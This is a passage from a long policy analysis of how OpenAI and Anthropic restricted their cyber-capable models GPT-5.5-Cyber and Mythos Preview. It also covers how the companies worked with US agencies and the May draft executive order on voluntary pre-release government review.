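- leadership of a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share warnings and deploy urgent fixes.

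All of these would have the government provide information or coordinate. OpenAI did not propose that officials approve models before release. It also did not mention government testing before release, although it had had an agreement with CAISI for such testing since 2024.

### From Altman's post to the launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on X. Dataconomy (2026) dates the post 30 April, while PYMNTS's *OpenAI Will Arm Critical Cyber Defenders With Frontier Model* dates it Wednesday 29 April, probably because of the time difference. Altman wrote that the rollout to "critical cyber defenders" would begin within days and that OpenAI would work with "the entire ecosystem and the government to figure out trusted access for cyber".

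Altman did not name an agency, and "figure out" suggests that the terms were still undecided. With the rollout only days away, officials could hardly have decided who would qualify for the first round, though they might have influenced later rounds.

In early May, Lehane was more specific, saying that CAISI had been given early access to GPT-5.5 and was going to test the Cyber version as well. This was the closest any of OpenAI's statements that spring came to describing a pre-release review, because he named an agency and said what it was doing. The access he described had already been given, but the test of the Cyber version was still only planned, and OpenAI was about to give that model to customers.

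When OpenAI opened the preview on 7 May, it wrote that its approach had been "informed by conversations with cybersecurity and national security leaders" in federal and state government and in large companies. The action plan contains almost the same sentence, with "experts" in place of "leaders". Because of this repetition, the sentence is poor evidence that anyone in government had reviewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in particular. The repetition also shows that OpenAI did not come up with the sentence in response to the Times report of 4 May. The announcement does not mention CAISI or attribute any change in the model or its safeguards to official advice.

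OpenAI said that how fast it expanded access would depend on its confidence about who was using the model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had authorisation. It expected to admit more people as its identity checks and monitoring improved. From 1 June, individual users of the most permissive models would also have to protect their accounts against phishing. OpenAI set these conditions itself and would judge when users had met them. It also said that GPT-5.5-Cyber had helped confirm serious vulnerabilities in critical systems during early testing, but left the details for a later report.

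### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic restricted its release mainly because it did not trust its own filters. In April it planned to test new filters first on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk. Two months later it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public with filters. This disagreement probably mattered more than the one about which defenders deserved access. If filters work, a company can release the model to the public and limit only the permissive version to approved users; otherwise it has to restrict the whole model.

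Early users also influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict the launch. The company had been testing the model internally and with an even smaller group of outsiders beforehand. "The feedback was overwhelmingly clear to us", Logan Graham of Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, emphasised that defenders would have only a short head start. At a Washington conference in mid-April, he said Mythos was not a "special model" (Fortune, 2026). He predicted that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese models with downloadable weights would follow a year to a year and a half later.

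OpenAI made much the same forecast but drew the opposite conclusion about access. A short lead can be a reason to fix the most widely used software first, while few people have the tool, or to distribute the tool as fast as possible. The better choice depends largely on where the dangerous flaws are. A small group of maintainers can repair the Linux kernel for everyone who installs the update, but someone has to examine a hospital's own network to find a mistake in it. Glasswing was well suited to shared software, and Trusted Access to the many organisations with flaws in their own systems.

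### What Anthropic said it had told officials

The April announcement mentions "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defence, but does not identify the officials. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), an unnamed Anthropic official said the company had briefed senior people across the government on the model's full capabilities before any external release, and that its discussions had included CISA and CAISI. The official called bringing the government in early "a priority from the start".

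How early the briefings took place depends on what the official meant by "external release". Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so if the official meant the first use by outsiders, the briefings must have taken place in March or before. If the official meant the announcement, they could have taken place only days before it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives some support to the earlier date, since it reported on 26 March that Anthropic was privately warning government officials about the next big advance in AI.

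By then the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Clark called the disagreement "a narrow contracting dispute" and said it should not get in the way of national security (Alper, 2026, *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model*). "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, and promised that Anthropic would discuss its next models with officials too. Fortune reported on 17 April that the White House chief of staff was to meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

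Anthropic held briefings for the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, the first on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber. The sessions dealt mainly with defending agencies against attacks that use advanced AI, according to several people familiar with them cited in Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In mid-May, Anthropic executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on how well Mythos could detect vulnerabilities.

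Anthropic wrote in April that governments had an essential role in keeping the American lead in AI and in "assessing and mitigating the national security risks" of AI models. It offered to help local, state and federal representatives with both. This goes somewhat further than OpenAI's plan, because officials can't assess a model's risks without examining the model or at least seeing someone else's test results. Anthropic did not say whether an official who found a serious risk could require anything of the developer. It also suggested that an independent body, with members from the private and public sectors, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing, but it did not propose that this body license models.

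### Altman's attack on Anthropic's approach

In an April interview on the podcast *Core Memory*, Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to sell Mythos. He compared the company to someone who says he has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offers you a shelter for $100 million, if he accepts you as a customer. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays Business Insider's account of the interview, reports that Altman also said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify that.

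Altman acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were legitimate and that developers would have to release some very dangerous models differently, but said OpenAI would still lean towards wider releases. Before the end of the month, he announced a restricted release of his own. This was consistent with his concession, but it makes the attack look partly like salesmanship. The two companies are close rivals, and Amodei had left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

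The complaint about marketing has some merit. Glasswing introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers, and once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. On the other hand, the $100 million in Altman's joke matches the value of the credits Anthropic had offered to give away. The flaws were also real, as the maintainers who patched them could confirm.

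The more serious charge, that Anthropic wanted to keep control for itself, fits the company's statements poorly. Anthropic had said from the first day that it hoped to make models of this class widely available. In its 2 June announcement, which does not reply to Altman, it wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, which is close to what OpenAI had argued in April. By August Anthropic was offering the successor model, Mythos 5, through its security product, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the original restriction as having given defenders a window of time.

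OpenAI's more measured version of the criticism has held up better. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW for *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, the company contrasted restricting access tightly to a few approved partners with "responsible, trusted access for defenders". In April, a defender outside Glasswing had no way to use Mythos Preview, however good its reasons, but it could apply to OpenAI for access.

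### The part each company gave the government

The table compares the two companies' positions in April and early May.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the users | OpenAI, from defenders who applied | Anthropic, which selected organisations |
| How wide access should be | Wide among vetted defenders, with a filtered model for the public | Narrow at first, then wide once the safeguards were good enough |
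| Government as tester | CAISI, by Lehane's account | A role in "assessing" risks, and discussions with CAISI |
| Government as customer | Agencies at every level, vetted like other applicants | At least two federal organisations had access in April |
| Government as co-selector | Advice on which sectors and uses should come first | Talks about adding further organisations |
| Government as regulator | Absent from the action plan | Absent from the April announcement |

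Both companies presented the government most clearly as a customer. OpenAI promised access to agencies at every level, and the NSA was testing Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. The companies treated foreign governments as customers too. In early June OpenAI extended GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European users, including the EU AI Office, and Anthropic opened Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026). The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so OpenAI was offering its product to one of its regulators.

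OpenAI and Anthropic were least clear about whether officials could help choose the users. Axios wrote in April that both companies were working with government agencies "to determine who will have access". This could mean that agencies were deciding which of their own staff needed the models, or that they were helping decide which companies got them. OpenAI's published plan supports only a modest role for officials, in which they name priorities and OpenAI picks the applicants. Anthropic seems to have chosen the first Glasswing members itself, but this changed during the spring. After the White House objected to its plan to expand, Anthropic was discussing further members with the government.

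A company has some reason to involve officials in choosing partners, because having consulted the government helps if a partner leaks the model. But an official who can object to a proposed partner has a kind of veto over the release, and in April the White House had tried to use such a veto without any written rule. Neither company addressed this possibility in its public documents.

### Briefings, early access and tests

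Some claims about what the companies did are easier to establish than others. In a briefing, officials learn what the company chooses to tell them. Early access lets them try the model themselves, and a proper test gives them results to compare with the company's own.

Axios described OpenAI's Washington event in detail, and several people confirmed Anthropic's sessions for chief information officers. Evidence of the earliest briefings on Mythos, before its launch, comes only from Anthropic and one unnamed employee. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented discussions with CISA and CAISI, since either agency could deny them, but no official has described what they covered.

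The evidence that CAISI had early access to GPT-5.5 is Lehane's statement, which is consistent with OpenAI's agreement with CAISI. The best public record of a government testing these models comes from Britain's AISI, which published its results for Mythos Preview and later for GPT-5.5. An American official could learn more from those reports than from anything either company had published about its work with CAISI.

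There is much less evidence that the government changed anything. OpenAI said that conversations had "informed" its approach, and Anthropic credited its June expansion partly to "close collaboration" with the US government. Such wording can obscure disagreement. At the start of May, days after the White House had opposed the plan to enlarge Glasswing, an Anthropic spokesperson described the talks to Axios as "collaborative conversations" and thanked the administration for its "continued partnership", without mentioning the disagreement.

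### Why the companies cooperated

If the cooperation was mainly about security, there should be some evidence that it made systems safer. On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It said the slow part was now the human work of verifying, disclosing and patching them. The count is Anthropic's own, and unpatched flaws are still dangerous, but this is strong evidence that the restricted release helped defenders.

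The discoveries are weaker evidence that cooperating with the government helped. They came from giving Mythos to organisations that maintain important software, which Anthropic could have done without briefing any officials. Better evidence would be an agency repairing a federal system because of a briefing, or a company tightening a safeguard after a CAISI test. The launch announcements for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber contain no such example. The sessions for chief information officers were probably still useful, because many agencies depend on old systems that are hard to patch and needed to know what was coming.

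Some agencies also wanted access for more than defence. Anthropic had briefed officials on how Mythos could be used for attack, and intelligence agencies are known to keep exploits for later use. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov/FCW that the model had obvious potential for offensive work. But Adamski said that an agency that finds a flaw in an adversary's network may find the same flaw in US networks, and must then be able to defend against it. Whether government access makes the public safer therefore depends partly on whether agencies report the flaws they find or keep them secret.

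Axios reported, from sources at the companies, the less flattering explanation that the developers wanted to avoid "more draconian steps". That phrase is Axios's summary and does not single out a company, so it cannot be attributed to OpenAI or Anthropic alone. The same report said that the developers also wanted to get defensive tools to defenders more quickly. The wish to avoid stricter measures fits what both companies offered, which was to give officials briefings, accounts and tests by agreement while the developer still decided when to release.

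The threat of regulation may have led the companies to publicize their cooperation more, but it probably did not start that cooperation. OpenAI published its action plan, and Altman promised to work with the government, in the same week that White House officials briefed the companies on the administration's plans. But Baker had already presented the main requests in OpenAI's plan at the April event, and Anthropic was warning officials in March, before anyone had reported a plan for vetting.

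Both companies also had business reasons to be on good terms with Washington. Nextgov/FCW reported that the State Department had moved its internal AI system from Anthropic's Claude to an OpenAI model. Anthropic needed to win back agencies that Trump had told to stop using its products, and Axios had predicted in March that the coming models would make the government more eager for a deal. A company in that position would want officials to see what its new model could do even if it did not fear regulation.

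Anthropic's restraint is hard to explain as lobbying, because keeping its best model off the general market was expensive. OpenAI gave up less. It later called for mandatory testing, which suggests it was not simply trying to avoid rules, though a company that already submits to tests may lose little when its competitors have to do the same.

If the companies hoped that cooperation would protect them from stricter measures, it did not protect Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that in June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Mythos and another model, Fable 5.

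## The draft executive order of May and how its review would have worked

The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have settled some of the questions officials had left open in their talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its text leaked after he called off the signing. Politico published the seven-page document on 22 May, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026). Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The order was titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Section 2 covered the government's own cyber defences, and Section 3 covered the review of AI models before release.

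### The review in Section 3

The Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and CISA (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security) would have had 60 days to set up the review. They would have had to consult the White House chief of staff, ONCD, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST. The draft does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that was already testing models.

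The agencies would first develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. AISI's 32-step network attack is a public example. The agencies would then set a threshold, and a model that scored above it would be a "covered frontier model". The draft doesn't specify the threshold or indicate what the tasks would be.

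Keeping such a test secret would prevent developers from tuning models to its tasks, and the NSA could draw on what it knows about real attacks. But outsiders could not check what the threshold was or whether it had changed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raised this concern about the same provision in the signed order, noting that officials could widen or narrow the review without public notice or consultation. Under the draft, agencies would share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score but could not insist on it.

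The NSA director would have made the central decision, after consulting ONCD, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Pentagon. The clause has the director choose the threshold, while a later clause leaves it to "the U.S. Government" to determine whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators assumed that the director would decide both, which is plausible, since the NSA would know the test best. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

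*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects more to the role of the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which it takes as a sign that political expertise would come before technical expertise. That reads a lot into a clause that only required the agencies to consult Wiles and to do so through the National Cyber Director.

While a model was still in development, its developer could ask the government whether it qualified, but did not have to. The signed order kept this arrangement, though Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. This is probably right for models already on sale, because the NSA can test those like any other customer, but the agency would still need the developer to hand over an unreleased model.

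If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days, under conditions covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The condition on use could have mattered a great deal because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, spies on foreign networks. A developer might want a promise that the agency would only test the model and not use it in its operations. The draft left such terms for the agencies to settle later with the developers. It also set no deadline for finishing a test.

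According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official who had seen the draft said the purpose was to have agencies test models more thoroughly themselves. The official said earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" from companies, which explained what they expected their models to do, but the government now felt ready to take a model and work out the rest itself.

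The developer and the government would also have chosen together which "trusted partners" got early access. This would have formalized a role officials had tried to play in April, when they objected to Anthropic's plan to enlarge Glasswing. The draft does not specify who would decide if the two sides disagreed. Since the framework was voluntary, a developer could presumably have gone ahead with its own list, though this might have damaged its relations with Washington.

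Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warn that giving officials a say in choosing partners lets them pick winners and losers, and that organisations left out may be less prepared for new threats. The concern is fair, because a bank that gets a covered model months before its rivals can repair its systems first. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought these drawbacks acceptable, given how serious the threats were.

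### When the 90 days would have ended

Most reports said the government would get models 90 days before their public release. The first detailed account, Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026), said "at least 90 days before public release". The Information and *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) correctly described 90 days as the maximum, but they too counted back from the public release.

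The leaked clause has a different end point. Developers could give the government access for up to 90 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to get the model. The 90 days would therefore be counted back from the day the model reached its first outside partners. A restricted release such as Glasswing would count as the end point even if the public never got the model, whereas most of the proposals reported in early May had referred only to public release.

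The mistake is understandable because the early reporters relied on a readout and on people who had attended briefings, and officials may have described the plan that way themselves. The Washington Times (2026) correctly described the plan on 22 May as a preview "ahead of release to partners, let alone the general public". The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, interprets the matching clause in the signed order the same way.

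Under the draft, partners would get the model after the government's period of access, and the draft doesn't set how long the partners' period lasts. A developer that used the full 90 days and then gave its partners two months would release the model publicly about five months after handing it to the government. If the 90 days ran to public release instead, partners could use the model during the same three months as the government, which could shorten the public's wait.

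The wording is awkward for a developer that releases a model straight to the public, because there would be no partner release to count back from. The drafters seem to have assumed that every covered model would go to partners first, as Mythos Preview had.

### Whether a developer could have refused

The final clause of Section 3 provided that nothing in the section would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* was therefore wrong that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models, and The Record was wrong when it later called the 90 days "previously mandated".

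Older drafts may explain some of the confusion. Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) reported that members of the administration had earlier considered an order requiring that officials get early access to new models. That version did not last long, and by 8 May Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that stopped short of requiring government approval.

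Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the order as explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime, which is slightly too strong. The licensing clause governs how to read Section 3. It does not stop an agency from using its powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserved. Section 5 also contained the usual provision that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt pushed into the review could not have gone to court based on the licensing clause alone.

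Pressure could also come from outside the government. Ropes & Gray points out that companies could come to feel they must comply with the review windows and the tier of trusted partners. For example, a hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one the NSA had seen, which would give a competitor a commercial reason to volunteer its own model for review. A similar fear helped to stop the signing, and the clause could not have removed it.

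### The dates for GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview

OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders on 7 May. If those defenders count as trusted partners, the government's access period is counted back from that date. The table gives the earliest date access could have begun under the draft's 90 days, the 30 days in the order signed in June, and the 14 days some companies wanted. It does the same for Mythos Preview, counting back from Anthropic's announcement.

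| Restricted release | 90 days | 30 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | 6 February | 7 April | 23 April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 7 January | 8 March | 24 March |

OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4-Cyber, the forerunner of GPT-5.5-Cyber, until April, so it may not have had a finished GPT-5.5-Cyber to hand over on 6 February. The draft allowed for this by letting developers ask about models still in development, but a test of an unfinished version can understate the released model's capabilities, as AISI's results for two successive checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggest. A review that began in February would have needed a second test closer to May to be useful.

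For Mythos Preview, a 90-day window would have overlapped with the worst of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would have been sharing its best model with the NSA for about seven weeks when Trump banned its products from federal agencies on 27 February. The Mythos dates are probably too late, because many Glasswing partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. If their first use counts as the release to partners, every date in that row should be several weeks earlier.

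It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.5-Cyber would have needed its own review, since it differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. The draft's benchmark was to measure capabilities, so the two versions would probably have scored about the same if the NSA tested models with their safeguards reduced, as CAISI often does. GPT-5.5 would then have been the covered model, and the Cyber version, released two weeks later, would have brought nothing new to test. The 90-day limit would have been counted back from GPT-5.5's release in late April, to late January.

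If the NSA instead tested each model as sold to customers, GPT-5.5 would have refused many of the tasks and might have scored below the threshold, while GPT-5.5-Cyber would have done them and exceeded the threshold. The review would then have covered the version that only vetted professionals could use and missed the one on sale to the public. That would be an odd result for a security measure, because an attacker who got past the public model's filters would have much the same abilities.

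The word "capabilities" and the purpose of the review both favour testing with reduced safeguards. But the draft does not define "model" or explain when a retrained or more permissive version becomes a new one. The agencies would have had to decide that within their 60 days. If every new version counted, the NSA would have received a steady stream of near-identical models, but a looser definition could have left gains like those of the second Mythos checkpoint unexamined.

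Choosing partners jointly would also have worked differently for the two companies. Anthropic had picked about fifty organisations for Glasswing, a list short enough for officials and the company to review name by name. OpenAI took applications from individual defenders. Officials could hardly have discussed each applicant, so they would more likely have agreed on admission criteria with OpenAI, which is closer to the advisory role OpenAI had offered them in April.

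### The clearinghouse and the duties on agencies

Section 2 placed requirements only on the government. Its main new institution was an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which the Treasury had to form within 30 days in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose to join.

The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, verify reported flaws, decide which needed fixing first and help distribute the patches. Without coordination, if three banks scanned the FFmpeg video library with different models and found the same flaw, the library's maintainers would have three reports to verify. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning beforehand and send the maintainers one confirmed report. This was a sensible focus, since patching already lagged behind discovery, and OpenAI had asked for a similar hub in April.

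Some reports misdescribed the clearinghouse's work. In *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*, Gold and Holmes of CNN wrote that it would look for vulnerabilities in the unreleased AI models themselves. The draft order refers to software vulnerabilities generally, with AI as one way to find them.

The choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry. CISA and NIST usually lead on serious vulnerabilities, and a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said it was unclear what "substantive expertise" the Treasury had. CSIS and Frazier and Rozenshtein both link the choice to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's leading part in the response to Mythos. In April, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called an urgent meeting of financial executives about the model. CSIS adds that the choice reflects the importance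 of protecting banks. Neither explanation shows that the Treasury could also run a clearinghouse for hospitals and power companies, and CSIS doubts that the right offices would be in charge.

A shared list of unpatched flaws would also be useful to anyone planning an attack. The draft has no rules on how the clearinghouse would protect the list, or on whether the NSA could exploit a flaw it learned about there before the maintainers fixed it. Companies would probably have wanted answers on both points before they joined.

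Other parts of the draft gave agencies these tasks:

- The Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War had 30 days to prioritise the defence of national security systems and the Pentagon's own networks.
- CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to expand the use of defensive AI tools. It also had to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".
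- The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, had 30 days to look for grant money that could go to developers of AI vulnerability detection.
- The Office of Personnel Management had 60 days to expand the hiring of security specialists through the US Tech Force, a group of engineers recruited to modernise government computers.
- The attorney general had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This relied on existing laws and created no new offence.

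The draft required CISA to start helping small hospitals and banks get covered frontier models after 30 days, but gave the agencies 60 days to decide which models were covered. The help for rural hospitals would also have depended on an agency that was short of staff. The administration had been cutting CISA, and its workforce, Mitchell notes, had shrunk by about a third since Trump's second term began. The draft also made all of this work subject to available funds.

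### The bargaining of 7 to 20 May

On 7 May Mitchell reported that one or more orders were likely within two weeks. The next day Bloomberg described a draft without mandatory approval, so that requirement seems to have been dropped first. The dispute was then over which agency would do the testing.

*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, proposed a new centre for evaluating AI models under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected because their department already had CAISI, according to Defense One (2026). *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Washington Post reporters Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person describing the struggle as a "knife fight". The reporters' sources also blamed White House "sensitivity" for the removal of CAISI's page about its new testing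 agreements.

The NSA had the deeper knowledge of real attacks. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models, though he also wanted the Commerce Department involved. Uren agreed that the agencies should take part but thought they should not be responsible for the whole task, because advanced models also raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. The draft avoided much of that objection by limiting its benchmark to cyber abilities. It also left CAISI's existing agreements in place, so CAISI could continue other kinds of testing.

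Neither side got everything it wanted. The draft created no new intelligence centre, but it gave the NSA director the decision on the threshold and limited the Commerce Department to a consulting role for NIST's director. ONCD's role may have shrunk late in the talks. On 20 May Mitchell's sources still expected the order to give that office 60 days to write the framework, but the leaked text assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with ONCD.

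Trump's trip to China also slowed the work. An industry source told Axios on 13 May that the administration might wait for the summit's outcome before making final decisions. Another said that companies wanted a settled process for the next breakthrough so that nobody had to invent one "on the fly" each time. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative supporters of the president pressed for a stricter order, writing to urge mandatory testing of advanced models.

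ONCD briefed the industry on the planned order on Tuesday 19 May, two days before the intended signing. The Information lists the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI among those present, along with cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks. According to Gold and Holmes, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been discussing the order with the White House.

The length of the government's access was still in dispute. Two sources told Gold and Holmes that some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* also reports the push for 14 days. Neither account names the companies, so it is not known whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

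Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day wait is a real disadvantage, because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, several reviews would have overlapped. Frazier and Rozenshtein ask whether CAISI could have handled that many, but the draft assigned the benchmark to other agencies, whose capacity is just as uncertain.

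How much time the government needed depended on how it planned to use it. The companies' figure of 14 days might have been enough to measure a model's abilities, since a model can work through a simulated network in hours. Repairing federal systems before the model spread would take far longer, which suits the draft's longer period. The draft did not choose between testing models and giving defenders a head start, which may be why the two sides were so far apart.

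An industry source told Axios that it was unclear whether a company sharing a model with Washington for up to 90 days could let an allied government run its own safety tests during that time. If Britain's AISI, for example, counted as one of the "other trusted partners", it would have had to wait until the American period ended and would have published its results later.

The leaked draft also did not say what would happen if the review found a model dangerous. Mitchell's sources said on 20 May that the order would postpone that question. An agency that discovered a serious risk on day 60 could tell the developer, ask for more time or argue for a shorter list of partners, but Section 3 gave it no power to require either change. The agencies could have written such steps into the framework, but only as terms that developers could refuse.

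## The cancelled signing of 21 May and the order signed on 2 June

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office, where Trump was to sign the order the following afternoon. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that it called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The guests received an email with an apology and a promise of details about a future date.

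That Thursday morning, Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to do anything that would get in the way of the United States' lead over China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes a longer version of the remarks, in which he praised AI for bringing in jobs and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." He did not say which provisions he disliked, so most of what is known about his reasons comes from other people, nearly all unnamed.

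### Sacks's intervention

The cancellation surprised many administration officials. Two days earlier, Vice President Vance had told a press briefing that the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He declined to discuss the order's details and gave no hint that it might not be signed.

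Officials also thought they had the support of David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised the president. Cairncross had briefed him that week together with two others who had worked on the draft, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf. Sacks told them he could accept the order, though he pushed for a shorter period of government access, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a syndicated Washington Post report.

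Sacks began raising objections on Wednesday night. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official who said Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", and "derailed it". Gizmodo, relaying Politico's reporting, said Sacks took his case to Trump on Wednesday night, so they may have spoken more than once. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

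Sacks's reversal was perhaps less complete than the official suggested. He had already asked for a shorter window when the drafters briefed him, and this was the main concession he had won by 2 June.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and the absent chief executives

Accounts conflict over when Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called Trump. Axios reported that both men and Sacks spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Post's sources also credited Musk and Zuckerberg with helping to persuade him. But one of those sources said the two men called on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing, and that Trump then told his staff the order could not move forward.

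Musk called the Post's account false. He wrote on X that he had spoken to Trump only after Trump declined to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to an AFP report carried by Gulf News.

These denials contradict Axios's timing but fit the more detailed chronology in the Post. Calls on Thursday afternoon could not have caused a cancellation that Trump had announced that morning, though they could have made it harder for his staff to bring the same text back the next week. The evidence that Sacks influenced the cancellation is much stronger, since sources for several news organisations agree that he spoke to Trump before the announcement.

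The lobbying went beyond calls to the president, and Semafor reported that Musk and others had found sympathy among officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vance's office. Both Musk and Zuckerberg had a commercial interest in the outcome, because their companies build models that the review might have covered. Musk's position is less clear than Zuckerberg's, because xAI had agreed only two weeks earlier to let CAISI test its models.

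Four people familiar with the planning told Politico that the delay was partly due to chief executives receiving their invitations too late to attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were going to send less senior people. This is compatible with reports that executives were already in the air, since those executives may not have been company chiefs. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) adds that several of the absent chief executives had still signalled support for the order.

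Trump criticised the text, and it had changed by the time he signed it. A thin guest list would not explain either fact, though it might explain the new date for the ceremony. A source who spoke to Axios thought the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as something wanted by "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear disaster from AI. Trump was probably already inclined to agree with Sacks.

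### Who wanted the order signed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the administration officials who wanted Trump to sign. Semafor's source said OpenAI also supported the order, and Cai and colleagues describe the company as supportive of the order's "contours". OpenAI's Chris Lehane had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government".

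Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic had also indicated it was in favour. He quotes no statement from the company, but Anthropic publicly welcomed the almost identical order in June. Supporters of a review did not necessarily agree with every term. One of Politico's sources said industry officials wanted a 14-day window and wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The draft had largely given the agencies that role by letting the NSA's director set the threshold.

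The most prominent supporters outside government and industry thought the order too weak. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives had written to the president that week in a letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group with the slogan "technology should serve humans…not replace them". Kahn writes that the signatories wanted the government to test and approve powerful models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the request as mandatory testing, which need not include a power of approval. According to Gizmodo, the letter also urged Trump to sign the order, which expressly ruled out the licensing some signatories may have wanted.

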